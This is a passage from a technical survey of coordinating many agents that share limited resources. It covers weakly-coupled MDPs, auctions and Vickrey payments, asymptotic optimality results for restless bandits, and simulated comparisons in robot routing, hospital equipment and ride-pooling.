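- **No use without ownership.** The total frequency of agent i's actions that need item o, divided by a constant X, is at most δᵢ(o).

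Under the last condition, if δᵢ(o) is 0, every action that needs the item must have frequency zero. If δᵢ(o) is 1, the condition has no effect, provided X is at least as large as any possible total frequency. An agent's frequencies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so X can be set to that value.

In Dolgov and Durfee's two-firm example, a second delivery firm earns 12 instead of 10 for appliances when its truck is sound. The firms share two trucks, one forklift and one mechanic, and both start with sound trucks. The forklift adds 45.3 to the first firm's value and 55.8 to the second's, so the second firm gets it. The total value is then 50 + 105.8 = 155.8. They print 112.4 for the second firm, but the rewards they list give (12 + 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 105.8. Both values lead to the same best allocation.

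Listing bundles for this example takes 16 yes-or-no variables, one for each firm and bundle. The program needs only 6, one for each firm and item, plus 30 ordinary variables for the frequencies. With 10 agents and 100 items, listing bundles would take about 10³¹ yes-or-no variables, while the program would need 1,000.

The problem remains NP-hard, and the solver may still have to search many combinations. It relies on upper bounds from versions of the program that allow fractional ownership, and these bounds can be loose. With γ = 0.9 and X = 10, an agent that uses an item once needs to own only a tenth of it, so ten such agents could share one item in the fractional version. Using a smaller X for items that agents can rarely use tightens the bounds.

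A policy counts as needing an item if there is any chance that it will use the item. The limit is therefore hard, and no two agents can need the same unit at once. Limiting expected use instead would make the program an ordinary linear program with the same weakness as the price relaxation.

Because the allocation is permanent, each agent can achieve its value, which doesn't overestimate future access to resources. But a permanent allocation is less flexible. In the earlier random-need example, the program must assign the unit in advance, so it earns 5 instead of 7.5.

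In *Combinatorial Resource Scheduling for Multiagent MDPs*, Dolgov, James and Samples (2007) allow items to be reassigned at every step. With three items and ten steps, listing every possible schedule would give an agent over a billion options (2³⁰). Their program instead needs 30 ownership variables per agent, plus a few for when the agent is active. It still fixes the whole schedule before the run starts, so it can't respond to how the agents' states turn out. It also earns 5 in the example.

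### Agents with reasons to lie

Agents may send a coordinator false reports. Cavallo and colleagues give the example of taxi drivers who misstate their location to get more fares. In Dolgov and Durfee's *Computationally-Efficient Combinatorial Auctions for Resource Allocation in Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2005), agents submit their MDPs as bids and make Vickrey payments, so each pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value of the others. In the two-firm example, the first firm would get the forklift if the second were absent, so the second firm pays 95.3 − 50 = 45.3. The first firm pays nothing. If it exaggerated its bid to win the forklift, it would gain 45.3 in value but pay 55.8.

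Under these payments, each agent does best by reporting truthfully, because its value minus its payment equals the total value of the allocation minus an amount it can't influence. Each agent therefore wants the auctioneer to find the true optimum. An agent can also rescale the variables in its part of the program so that the auctioneer can solve the program but can't work out the agent's transition probabilities or rewards. The auctioneer can still see which items each action needs.

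When agents' valuations satisfy the gross substitutes condition, Vickrey payments are closely related to item prices. Gul and Stacchetti showed that if there are enough copies of every agent and item, each agent's Vickrey payment equals the total price of its items at the lowest market-clearing prices.

The argument that agents should bid honestly holds only if the coordinator finds the exact optimum. Suppose it instead repeatedly awards the highest-value remaining pair in the earlier example, where P gains 10 from the scanner or 9 from the technician and Q gains 9 from the scanner. If P bids honestly, it gets the scanner and pays 9 for displacing Q, for a profit of 1. If P claims that the scanner is worth only 8, it gets the technician, Q gets the scanner, and P pays nothing, for a profit of 9. In this example the lie also raises the total, but the coordinator can no longer trust the bids.

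Cavallo and colleagues consider agents whose states are private and change over time. The coordinator knows every agent's MDP but must ask each agent for its current state at every step. It then carries out the optimal joint action and pays each agent the sum of the others' rewards in that step. Each agent's own reward plus this payment equals the team's total reward, so reporting the true state is best for each agent as long as the others also do so and all share the same discount factor. With n agents, the payments total n − 1 times the optimal value.

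To recover this money, the coordinator charges each agent a fixed amount per step, based on what it expects the others to earn from the known starting state. No later report can change this charge, so honesty remains best, and expected net payments are zero. An agent can still lose money if the others earn less than expected. In one example, agent 1 has an equal chance of earning 0 or 1 and then earns that same amount at every step, while agent 2 earns 0.4 per step. Agent 2 receives agent 1's reward and pays 0.5, so if agent 1 earns 0, agent 2 loses 0.1 at every step and would rather leave. The coordinator must also solve the joint problem exactly, which is usually infeasible except in special cases such as the one the Gittins index solves.

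### Choosing a coordinator

| What the agents' values look like | Simplest sufficient coordinator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items, each extra one worth less | One item at a time to the largest gain | Best allocation |
| Different items, at most one per agent | Matching | Best allocation in polynomial time |
| Several items per agent, gross substitutes | Rising item prices | Best allocation, up to the price step |
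| Several items per agent, diminishing returns only | One item at a time, with new bids after each award | At least half the best total |
| Complements | Bundle bids, or the mixed-integer program if the allocation is permanent | Best allocation, but the search may take very long |

No row corrects bids that overestimate future access.

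## Why the loss shrinks with many similar agents

If the coordinator charges for the resource, the overestimate of future access shrinks as the population grows. In the earlier random-need example, two agents shared one unit, and each needed a unit worth 10 with probability ½. The price bound was 10 and the coupled value was 7.5. Now suppose N such agents share N/2 units, and the coordinator still sees who needs a unit before allocating any.

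An agent that always gets a unit when it needs one earns 5 on average. Pricing cannot lower the bound below 5 per agent, because the agents need N/2 units on average, which is exactly the supply. The price bound is therefore 5N. The coupled value is 10 times the average of the smaller of N/2 and the number of agents in need.

| Agents | Units | Price bound | Coupled value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
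| 2 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 43.8 | 12% |
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 480.1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 49,801 | 0.4% |

The gap shrinks relative to the bound because fluctuations in the agents' independent needs partly cancel out. Each agent adds ¼ to the variance of the number in need, so the standard deviation is √N/2. That is 5 agents, or 10% of the 50 units, when N is 100, and 50 agents, or 1% of the 5,000 units, when N is 10,000. The gap is about 0.4/√N of the bound, so it falls to 1% at about 1,600 agents.

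The total loss still grows with the number of agents N, from 2.5 with two agents to about 199 with 10,000. Researchers usually report the loss per agent. If that falls like 1/√N, the total grows like √N, and if it falls like 1/N, the total stays below a constant.

### A shortage does not average out

N/4 units are almost always too few for the agents who need one. The best price is 10, which leaves the agents with no profit, so the price bound is 10 × N/4 = 2.5N.

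| Agents | Units | Disjoint value | Price bound | Coupled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 9.38 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 49.93 |
| 100 | 25 | 500 | 250 | 250.00 |

The gap between the price bound and the coupled value now shrinks much faster than 1/√N. A unit goes unused only if fewer than a quarter of the agents need one, and with 100 agents that is more than five standard deviations below the average. The disjoint value stays at about twice the coupled value however many agents there are, because each agent plans separately as if a unit will be available.

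If the coordinator ignores the limit, its relative loss therefore does not shrink as agents are added. In k copies of the A, B, C example, there are 2k lasting jobs worth 10, k expiring jobs worth 1, k servers and two steps. The summed-value rule serves all the expiring jobs first and earns 11k, while the optimum is 20k, so the rule loses 45% for every k. With a price between 1 and 10 per service, the coordinator serves lasting jobs at both steps and earns 20k.

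### From the linear program to a policy

In most problems the agents keep changing state, so the coordinator needs a policy for every step. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and 20 machines. As before, an ill patient on a machine recovers by the next day with probability ¾, and one who waits stays ill. But now a well patient falls ill again with probability ¼ each day. The reward is 1 for each day a patient is well.

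Solving the linear program for the price relaxation gives the target frequencies. In a steady state, recoveries balance relapses, so ¾ of the number treated equals ¼ of the number well. With 20 patients on machines, 60 are well and 40 are ill. Adelman and colleagues plan for a population similarly. They look for the steady state with the best average health, and they add a limit on mortality so that letting some patients die can't improve the result.

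The target has to become a feasible action each day:

1. **Find each agent's ideal rule.** The target has half the ill patients on machines, so the rule for one patient is "if ill, use a machine with probability ½".
2. **Adjust for today's population.** If 46 patients are ill today, treating half of them would take 23 machines. The clinic treats 20 and lets the other 26 wait.
3. **Round to whole agents.** Hong and colleagues round down the number of agents assigned to each costly action, and leave the remaining agents idle. With four states and two costly actions, rounding leaves fewer than eight agents idle who should have been served, whether there are 100 agents or 100,000.
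4. **Steer the population back** if it is far from the target.

In the clinic, the last step is automatic. The 20 machines produce an average of 15 recoveries a day, so the gap between the number of well patients and 60 shrinks by a quarter each day on average, even if everyone starts out ill.

Other populations can get stuck. *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agents move around a ring of eight states. An agent needs service to move on from four of the states and needs to be left alone to move on from the other four. If too many agents gather in the states that need service, there isn't enough service for all of them to move on.

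One solution gives each agent a simulated twin that follows the ideal rule with no limit on service. Because the twins are independent, the number the rule serves stays close to capacity. The coordinator has as many real agents as possible take the same actions as their twins. Once an agent and its twin reach the same state, their states keep matching as long as the agent can copy the twin's action.

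Hong and colleagues' 2026 policy for several budgets instead splits the agents into groups. The largest group whose mix of states is close enough to the target follows steps 2 and 3. Some of the remaining agents follow the ideal rule, which moves them towards the target mix, and the rest stay idle to keep within the budgets. As the mix improves, agents join the group following steps 2 and 3. Another approach, which they credit to Gast and Narasimha, solves a linear program for the next several time steps, carries out only the first, and then solves it again.

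### What the guarantees require

In 1990 Weber and Weiss proved Whittle's conjecture about the index rule in large populations, but they assumed a global attractor, meaning that the population would approach the target mix from any starting point if every random change were replaced by its average. Fu and colleagues call this condition crucial for long-run objectives. Without it, the index rule can lose a constant amount per agent no matter how many agents there are. The condition is also hard to verify, and researchers mostly check it by simulation.

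Hong and colleagues' simulated twins gave the first guarantee of a loss per agent of order 1/√N without assuming a global attractor. In discrete time, the proof requires that an agent and its twin eventually reach the same state. *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (2024) removed that requirement. It assumes only that an agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts and that the agent doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

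Much smaller losses are possible under two further conditions, non-degeneracy and local stability.

Non-degeneracy means that the target leaves room to absorb small fluctuations. In a restless bandit, it requires exactly one state in which some agents are served and others are not. In the clinic with 20 machines, that state is being ill, because half of the ill patients wait. If a few more or fewer patients are ill than usual, all 20 machines are still busy, and the fluctuations cancel in the long run. The average number of well patients falls short of 60 by less than 0.01.

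With 25 machines, the target is 75 well patients and 25 ill ones, with every ill patient on a machine. A day with 22 ill patients leaves three machines idle, and a day with 28 leaves three patients waiting. Idle machines on one day can't make up for a shortage on another, so the clinic averages about three fewer well patients than the target. With 30 machines, the clinic has enough spare machines to absorb these fluctuations.

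Local stability means that small departures of the population from the target die out. In the clinic they shrink by a quarter each day. In other problems, changing who gets served to stay within the budget can push the population further from the target, so the next correction has to be larger.

Hong, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed in *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* that under these conditions the loss per agent in a restless bandit can fall exponentially with N, without the global attractor that earlier proofs of exponentially small losses had also needed. They also proved that, for a large class of locally unstable problems, no policy gets closer to the relaxed problem's bound than order 1/√N. This doesn't show that every policy performs badly, because the true optimum may itself lie that far below the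 bound.

These results are for identical agents, so the coordinator only needs to know how many are in each state. *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (Zhang, Hong and Wang, 2025) allows every agent to have different rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Its linear program has separate target frequencies for each agent, but its size grows only in proportion to N, so it can still be solved in polynomial time. The coordinator goes through the agents in a fixed order and lets each take its ideal action if the budgets allow. The loss per agent is of order 1/√N, provided that agents following their ideal rules settle into their long-run behavior at a speed that doesn't drop towards zero as N grows.

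In September 2026 Hong and colleagues proved that the loss per agent is of order 1/N for identical agents that share several budgets, even when costs depend on the agent's state. Their proof assumes non-degeneracy, local stability and the same basic condition on long-run behaviour. Their policy doesn't rank agents in a single priority order, because one order can't balance several budgets at once. The remaining loss comes from rounding.

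### When the target leaves no room

Degenerate problems are not rare. Yan, Wang and Ying (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/N) Optimality Gap in Restless Bandits through Gaussian Approximation*, found that about half of their randomly generated restless bandits were degenerate in some tests. They also gave a two-step example in which the linear program's bound exceeds the optimum by order 1/√N and the policy built from the program falls short of the optimum by the same order.

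A variation on the random-need example shows how a plan based on averages can lose value. Suppose there are 100 agents and 50 units, and each unit can be used today for a reward of 8 or kept for tomorrow's needs. On average, 50 agents will need a unit tomorrow, so the linear program keeps all 50 and earns 480.1. But the fiftieth unit has only about an even chance of being needed, so keeping it is worth less than the 8 it would earn today. The best plan uses four units today, keeps 46, and earns 486.0.

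Yan and colleagues improve on the linear program by adding random noise to its forecast, with the same variance as the real population, and then looking for the best policy close to the linear program's solution. For problems with a fixed number of steps and a unique solution to the linear program, the loss per agent falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, even in degenerate cases.

Fu and colleagues prove, without assuming non-degeneracy, that for a fixed number of steps and groups of identical agents, the probability of straying from the ideal path by more than any fixed margin falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. This doesn't make the average loss exponentially small. In the random-need example with 10,000 agents and 5,000 units, the number in need almost never differs from 5,000 by 10% or more, but it usually differs by a little, and the average gap is still 0.4%.

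### When separate values add up

Chen and Peng study whether a sum of separate agent values describes the value of a given joint policy. They measure how far the policy is from meeting their condition for an exact sum, and call this Markov entanglement after an analogous measure in quantum physics. It is the distance from the joint transition matrix to the nearest weighted combination of matrices in which the agents move independently. In a composite MDP, the entanglement is small if an agent's own state is nearly enough to predict its chance of being served.

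In the clinic, an ill patient's chance of getting a machine is the number of machines divided by the number of ill patients. On about two days in three, that chance is between 0.43 and 0.59 with 100 patients and 20 machines, and between 0.49 and 0.51 with 10,000 patients and 2,000 machines. In the larger clinic, each patient therefore faces nearly the same odds every day, regardless of how the others are doing.

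Chen and Peng proved that entanglement falls at least as fast as 1/√N for index policies in restless bandits, assuming non-degeneracy and a global attractor. If Eᵢ is agent i's entanglement and rᵢ its largest reward, the average error in the summed Q-values is at most

4γ/(1 − γ)² × (E₁r₁ + E₂r₂ + … + E_N r_N)

The total error therefore grows no faster than √N, while the total value typically grows in proportion to N. The error is averaged over joint states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one, so it can be larger in rarely visited states. The bound is also loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1, since its leading factor is 1,520 at γ = 0.95. In simulations with up to 1,800 agents, the entanglement estimated from a single run fell at the predicted rate.

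Low entanglement doesn't make a policy good. If the clinic gives out its 20 machines by lottery among all 100 patients, well or ill, the entanglement is zero, so the patients' separate values add up exactly. But on average only 37.5 patients are well, compared with almost 60 if the machines go to the ill. The best policy can also be entangled, as in the earlier example with two patients and one machine, where no sum of separate values could reproduce the policy's values. Separate values can help compare policies when entanglement is low, but judging how close a policy is to the optimum still requires an upper bound such as the price bound.

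### Where scale does not help

Most of these theorems give the rate at which the loss falls but not its constant factor, so they don't show how many agents are enough. They also assume that some quantities stay fixed as the population grows. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) fixes the number of budgets, the capacity per agent, and the largest reward and cost any one agent can have. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumptions, which fail in several common situations.

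The gap between the price bound and the coupled value depends more on the number of units than on the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each need one of 100 units with probability 1%, the gap is about 4%, the same as for 100 agents sharing 50 units in the table. If the same 10,000 agents share two operating theatres, and each needs one with probability 1 in 5,000, the gap is 27%. A single agent that can use up a large part of the capacity also makes the gap large.

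The loss may not shrink if each budget covers only particular agents, because the number of budgets can then grow with the population. Suppose 10,000 agents are in 5,000 pairs, and each pair has its own unit that nobody else can use. Every pair repeats the two-agent example, so the gap is 25%, compared with 0.4% if all the agents share the 5,000 units.

**Complements.** In the earlier example, patient P gained 10 from a scanner and a technician together, and patient T gained 6 from either one. The optimum was 10 and the price bound was 11. With two copies of each patient and item, one P can have a scanner and a technician while the two Ts take the other two items, for a total of 22, which matches the doubled bound. Scale therefore removes this gap when there are many interchangeable scanners and technicians and the coordinator accepts bids on pairs, but not when every item is unique. If the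 coordinator takes only single-item bids, every P still bids zero, however many copies there are.

Suppose a single event, such as a power cut, makes all N agents need a unit with probability ½, and otherwise none of them does. With N/2 units, the coupled value is 2.5N and the price bound is 5N. The gap is 50% at any size because the agents' needs are not independent, so they don't average out. Long-run average reward also doesn't depend on what happens in any limited period, so guarantees about it are of little use for a single emergency or the first weeks of a new service. Guarantees for a fixed number of steps cover such periods, but Hong and colleagues note that the bounds can grow faster than the number of steps.

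## Simulated comparisons of coordinators

Researchers measure how much a coordinator loses on small problems, such as a hospital with ten patients, by running several coordinators on the same simulated problems and comparing their total rewards. Guarantees for large populations don't give the size of these losses.

The difference between a coordinator's performance and the exact optimum is its loss. The difference from an upper bound, such as the price bound, is the most it can be losing. A comparison with another heuristic shows only which of the two does better on the simulated problems.

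Coordinators can also differ in both how they value the future and how they choose a joint action. To find out which difference produced a gain, a study has to change one and keep the other fixed, and many studies don't.

### Robots that divide up targets

Koenig and colleagues study robots that must visit each of a set of targets once, with as little total travel as possible. The robots don't have to return. Once they know the terrain, nothing is random, and a robot evaluates a set of targets by the length of its shortest route through them. No bid can overestimate future access, so these comparisons test only how the coordinator divides the targets.

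In a parallel auction, every robot bids its distance to every target, and all targets go to their lowest bidders at once. In a sequential auction, the coordinator assigns one target per round, and each robot bids the distance that the target would add to its route, given the targets it has already won. In a combinatorial auction, robots bid on every set of targets, and the coordinator picks the combination with the lowest total bid that covers all targets, so the result is optimal by construction.

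Parallel bidding does not account for the savings from visiting neighbouring targets on one trip. Suppose ten robots stand in a row, each 100 metres from its own target, and neighbouring targets are one metre apart. Each robot is closest to its own target, so all ten drive 100 metres, for a total of 1,000 metres. One robot could visit the whole row in 109 metres. The sequential auction finds this route because, after the first award, the winner bids about 1 for the next target while the other robots bid about 100.

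Koenig and colleagues use this layout to prove that the parallel auction can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. They also give two layouts with two robots and four targets. The parallel auction fails on both, and the sequential auction also fails on one of them.

| Layout | Parallel | Sequential | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten robots facing ten targets | 1,000 | 109 | 109 |
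| Two robots, four targets, first layout | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Two robots, four targets, second layout | 20 | 20 | 15 |

The sequential auction's total is never more than twice the optimum. Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, analysed several bidding rules for different team goals, and this bound applies when the goal is total distance. The argument has four steps:

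1. In each round, find the shortest link between an unsold target and any place that is a robot's starting point or a target already sold.
2. The robot whose route includes that place could drive to the new target and back, which adds at most twice the length of the link. The winning bid is the lowest one, so it is no higher than this.
3. Over all rounds, these shortest links add up to no more than the cheapest network that connects every target to some robot.
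4. The optimal routes form such a network, so their total length is at least as large.

The second step assumes that the distance between two points is the same for every robot and in both directions, and that no detour is shorter than the direct route. Finding the shortest route through many targets is NP-hard, but the bound also holds if each robot inserts the new target into its existing route where it adds the least distance.

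Koenig and colleagues state that the sequential auction came close to the optimum in experiments and did much better than the parallel auction, but their 2006 paper gives no figures.

### Small bundles and other repairs

The sequential auction can produce a total travel distance 50% longer than the optimum. Suppose robot 1 is at position 0 on a line, target 1 at position 1, robot 2 at position 2 and target 2 at position 3. Both robots bid 1 for target 1. If robot 2 wins the tie, taking target 2 as well adds 2 to its travel distance, while robot 1 would have to travel 3 to reach target 2. Robot 2 therefore wins both targets and travels 3. The optimal total is 2, with each robot taking the target to its right.

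Koenig and Tovey (2013), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Sequential Single-Item Auctions*, describe several changes to the auction. Three of them fix this example:

- **Bundle bids.** Each round allocates k targets, and robots bid on sets of up to k. With k = 2, the coordinator compares a total of 2 for one target each with a total of 3 for both targets going to robot 2.
- **Rollouts.** A robot bids the total distance that the whole team would travel if it won the target and the ordinary auction then allocated the rest. For target 1, robot 1 bids 2 and robot 2 bids 3.
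- **Regret clearing.** The coordinator first awards the target with the largest difference between the best and second-best bids. The bids for target 1 are both 1, and those for target 2 are 1 and 3. Robot 2 therefore wins target 2 first, and robot 1 then wins target 1.

Bundle bidding needs far fewer bids than there are bundles. With k = 2, each robot submits only three bids, its two lowest on single targets and its lowest on a pair. If two robots take one target each and both prefer the same one, one of them takes its second choice, so neither needs to bid on its third. With k = 3, seven bids are enough. With 20 unsold targets and k = 6, each robot submits 105 bids instead of 60,459.

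In *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues tested these auctions on routing problems for robots with limited capacity. They found that the team's cost can be substantially lower than with single-target bids. They changed only the allocation method, so the gain came from a better joint choice. Poor early assignments do more harm when capacity is limited, because a full robot cannot take a target that would have suited it better.

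*Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig et al., 2008) compared regret clearing with the standard sequential auction in four simulated settings, which combined two team goals with either a capacity limit or no limit. Regret clearing did better in three of them, although its worst-case guarantee is much weaker. Its total can be three times the optimum, and the proven upper bound is the optimum multiplied by twice the number of targets, or 40 times the optimum for 20 targets. Worst-case guarantees are therefore a poor guide to which coordinator does better on typical problems.

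Koenig and Tovey also describe a test in which robots deliver goods to rescue sites and the reward for each delivery falls with time. An auction took seconds to produce a surplus comparable to what a mixed-integer program found within a 12-hour limit. The program may have reached that limit before finding the best solution, so its surplus may be below the optimum.

### Distance is not the only yardstick

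Schneider, Balas and colleagues, in *Evaluating auction-based task allocation in multi-robot teams*, simulated three robots that visited eight targets in an office. They measured the distance the robots actually drove, including movements around one another, and the time until the last robot finished. They compared the parallel and sequential auctions with two simpler methods: round robin, which assigns targets in turn without bids, and the ordered auction, which sells targets one at a time from a fixed list. The results are averages over ten runs for one set of targets, with the robots starting either close together or spread out.

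| Method | Distance, close start (m) | Time, close start (s) | Distance, spread start (m) | Time, spread start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 35.4 | 478 | 44.7 | 605 |
| Ordered auction | 31.3 | 421 | 21.1 | 300 |
| Sequential auction | 28.7 | 435 | 17.7 | 229 |
| Parallel auction | 32.3 | 1,056 | 25.6 | 381 |

The sequential auction's routes were 11% shorter than the parallel auction's when the robots started close together and 31% shorter when they started spread out. The difference in time was larger. In the parallel auction from the close start, one robot was nearest to every target and won them all, so the other two never moved. The ordered auction finished slightly sooner than the sequential auction from the close start, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

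The sequential auction took about one second to allocate the targets, a small fraction of runs that lasted several minutes. The robots visited their targets in the order they won them, even when a different order would have been shorter, so part of the distance they travelled was due to poor routes rather than poor allocation.

Schneider and colleagues compare the methods only with one another, not with an optimum. Three robots can divide and order eight targets in about 1.8 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all using planned distances, so the comparison could have included an exact optimum for this problem size.

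None of these auctions accounts for tasks that haven't arrived yet. Koenig and Tovey give an example in which robot X can do tasks A and B, while robot Y can do only A. If A is on offer and X makes the better bid, X gets it, and no free robot can do B when it arrives. A combinatorial auction would have the same problem because B isn't on offer yet. The remedy is a bid that includes the value of keeping X free, which requires a forecast of future tasks.

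### The mixed-integer program against listing bundles

Dolgov and Durfee's tests compared computing effort instead of solution quality. Their mixed-integer program, which chooses the allocation and the agents' policies together, gives the same optimum as valuing every bundle and then picking the winners. It found optimal solutions within minutes on problems where each agent would otherwise have had to value up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles.

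That is about 10³⁰ bundles. A computer that valued a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

The comparison shows that exact allocation is possible at sizes where listing every bundle is not, even though both problems are NP-hard. But listing every bundle is the weakest method to compare against. The robot auctions use only a few small bundles, and a similar method might come close to the optimum in less time than the program. The number of bundles is also a poor measure of how hard the instances are for the program, because its running time depends on how tight its bounds are.

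Dolgov and Durfee explain that allocating the items only once, before anyone acts, keeps the problem manageable. If items could change hands, the states would have to record who held what, so earlier methods solved only trivial problems exactly and approximated the rest. The optimum in Dolgov and Durfee's tests is therefore the best permanent allocation.

### Patients who bid their regret

The hospital simulation by Hosseini and colleagues changes both the values and the method of allocation. A patient calculates its bids as follows:

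1. The patient's own MDP includes a probability of obtaining each item. This probability falls as the number of patients N grows. For a sick patient who still needs everything, the average chance of holding a given item at the next step is 5/(10 + N), which is 25% with 10 patients and 12.5% with 30.
2. The patient solves this MDP once, without looking at the other patients' states.
3. For each item, the patient compares its expected value if it gets the item now with its expected value if it doesn't. The difference is its bid, which Hosseini and colleagues call expected regret.

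The first step partly corrects the overestimate from assuming free access. It averages over the other patients, so the bid doesn't change when, for example, three of them become critical today. Hosseini and colleagues set the probabilities by hand and suggest that later work could learn them from data. They call the resulting values optimistic because the calculation assumes that after one step the patient can follow its optimal policy.

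Patients bid regret instead of value because two patients can value an item equally while only one has an alternative. Suppose one patient's value is 10 with the scanner and 9 without it, and another's is 8 with it and 2 without it. If they bid their values, the first wins and the total is 10 + 2 = 12. If they bid their regrets, 1 and 6, the second wins and the total is 9 + 8 = 17.

The item-by-item auction described earlier then runs once per time step. Hosseini, Hoey and Cohen (2012), in *A Market-Based Coordination Mechanism for Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, also let a losing patient take nothing for that step, which can be better than taking an item too early. They note that this auction is not optimal and leave bounds on its loss to future work.

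### Two small tables

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the loss with two tables of four patients and four items. In the first, which appeared earlier, all four patients rank the items the same way, and the auction earns 22 out of a possible 25. In the second, patient C's preferences differ from the others':

| Patient | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
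| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A, B and D all bid on item 4, and A wins it. C gets item 1, which nobody else bids for. B and D then compete for item 3, and D wins by 7 to 6. B is left with item 2, worth 3, and the total is 10 + 3 + 6 + 7 = 26. If B and D swapped items, B would gain 3 and D would lose 1, giving the optimal total of 28.

The same swap corrects the allocation in the first table. In both tables, the auction compares the two bids for item 3 without accounting for how much worse the losing bidder's remaining choices are.

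Matching finds both optima, and so does the regret-clearing rule from the robot auctions, however it breaks ties. That rule compares the two best bids for each item, whereas the regret in the hospital auction compares one patient's value with and without an item. In the second table, if A has already won item 4, D leads the next-best bidder by 2 on item 2 but only by 1 on item 3. The rule therefore gives D item 2 first, which leaves item 3 for B.

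The loss is 12% of the optimum in the first table and 7% in the second. Hosseini and colleagues call these the worst case and the average case, referring to how far the patients' preferences agree. The loss can exceed 12%. In the earlier example of two patients who wanted a scanner and a technician, giving each item to the highest bidder earned 10 out of a possible 18, a loss of 44%.

### The hospital against Monte Carlo planning

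In the full simulations, patients arrive together and start out sick. Each has one of several conditions, which determines the equipment the patient needs and how fast their health declines. The reward is 15 when a patient moves from sick to healthy and -5 when a patient moves from sick to critical. The main tests use four items and four conditions, and a run lasts ten steps per patient.

The strongest competing method is UCT, a form of Monte Carlo planning that works directly on the joint problem. At each decision it simulates many futures from the current joint state, trying different feasible joint actions and concentrating on those that have done well. It uses no bids or separate values, and it converges to the optimum given enough time and memory. The other competing methods are first come, first served; sickest first; and a version of the auction that allocates only one item per step.

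| UCT's time limit | Number of patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | Main test | UCT beats every other method |
| 120 seconds | More than 8 | UCT falls below the auction, to about the level of first come, first served |
| 10 minutes | Scaled up to 30 | The auction beats UCT on the larger problems |

The auction took less than 10 seconds in total for a run with 10 patients. Such a run has 100 decisions, so UCT would take more than eight hours if it used its full 300 seconds for each one. UCT does worse with more patients because the number of joint allocations grows quickly, leaving too few simulations of each to distinguish good allocations from bad ones. Four items can go to different patients in 1,680 ways with 8 patients and 657,720 ways with 30.

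These simulations have no exact optimum to compare with. UCT is a feasible policy, so its total is a lower bound on the optimum. If UCT earns more than the auction, the auction falls short of the optimum by at least the difference, but otherwise we can't tell how much the auction loses, because both may be far below the optimum.

An upper bound from the price relaxation would have filled this gap. For ten patients and 100 steps, the relaxation's linear program would have about 1.2 million unknowns, making it large but much easier to solve than the joint problem.

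The tests also don't show whether the auction did better because of better values or a better joint choice. Patients who bid their regret did about as well as patients who bid their value, so bidding regret made little difference here, though it mattered in the scanner example. Both versions beat the simple rules when there were more than six patients. The version that allocated one item per step did worse, but it also left equipment unused, so its result doesn't show whether choosing item by item is worse.

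Two further comparisons would separate the effects. Replacing the auction with matching while keeping the bids would measure the loss from choosing items one at a time. Solving each patient's MDP as if equipment were always available would measure the value of the access probabilities.

Simple rules caught up as the number of equipment types grew, because patients with different needs compete less. With 50 patients and 10 items, Hosseini and colleagues compared the auction only with those simple rules.

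### Learned values with a joint solver

Ride-pooling is a better test of future values because a computer can make a good joint choice at each step. A platform assigns groups of passengers to vehicles. Each group is a bundle, since two passengers travelling the same way may fit one vehicle well while two going in opposite directions may not fit at all. At each decision, an integer program picks the best combination in which each vehicle takes at most one group and each passenger belongs to at most one chosen group.

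Most earlier systems solved this problem for the current moment only. Shah, Lowalekar and Varakantham (2020), in *Neural Approximate Dynamic Programming for On-Demand Ride-Pooling*, added a forecast to each group's score:

1. List the groups of requests that each vehicle could serve within the passengers' time limits.
2. Score each group by its immediate reward plus a neural network's estimate of the vehicle's future value after accepting it.
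3. Let the integer program choose the combination with the largest total score.
4. Use the scores of the chosen assignments to train the network, and repeat.

The fourth step matters because each vehicle learns from what the coordinator assigns it, not from the best group it could have had alone. On records of real taxi trips, the method beat leading approaches by up to 16%. Those approaches also chose assignments jointly but ignored the future, so most of the gain probably came from the future values.

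Each vehicle's value still doesn't depend on what the other vehicles do now, so two vehicles heading for the same quiet district may both have high values there even though it has work for only one. To correct for this, Bose and Varakantham (2021), in *Conditional Expectation based Value Decomposition for Scalable On-Demand Ride Pooling*, estimate what the other vehicles are likely to do and average each vehicle's value over those possibilities. The scores remain separate, so the same kind of integer program can still choose the assignment. The correction increased the number of requests served by up to 9.8% over the uncorrected method, and it matters most when vehicles compete for few requests. This gain, too, came from better future values rather than from a better joint choice.

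A small example shows the benefit and the limit of such an average. Suppose two vehicles can each stay where they are, for an expected reward of 0.7, or move to a place where one passenger will appear with probability 0.8. If both move, each has an even chance of getting the passenger if one appears.

| Choice | Sum of uncorrected values | Sum of averaged values | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
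| One moves | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Both stay | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without a correction, the coordinator sends both vehicles and earns 0.8. If each vehicle expects the other to move with probability ½, its value of moving is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.6, so the coordinator keeps both in place and earns 1.4. The optimum is 1.5, but a single number per vehicle cannot represent that moving is worthwhile for exactly one of them.

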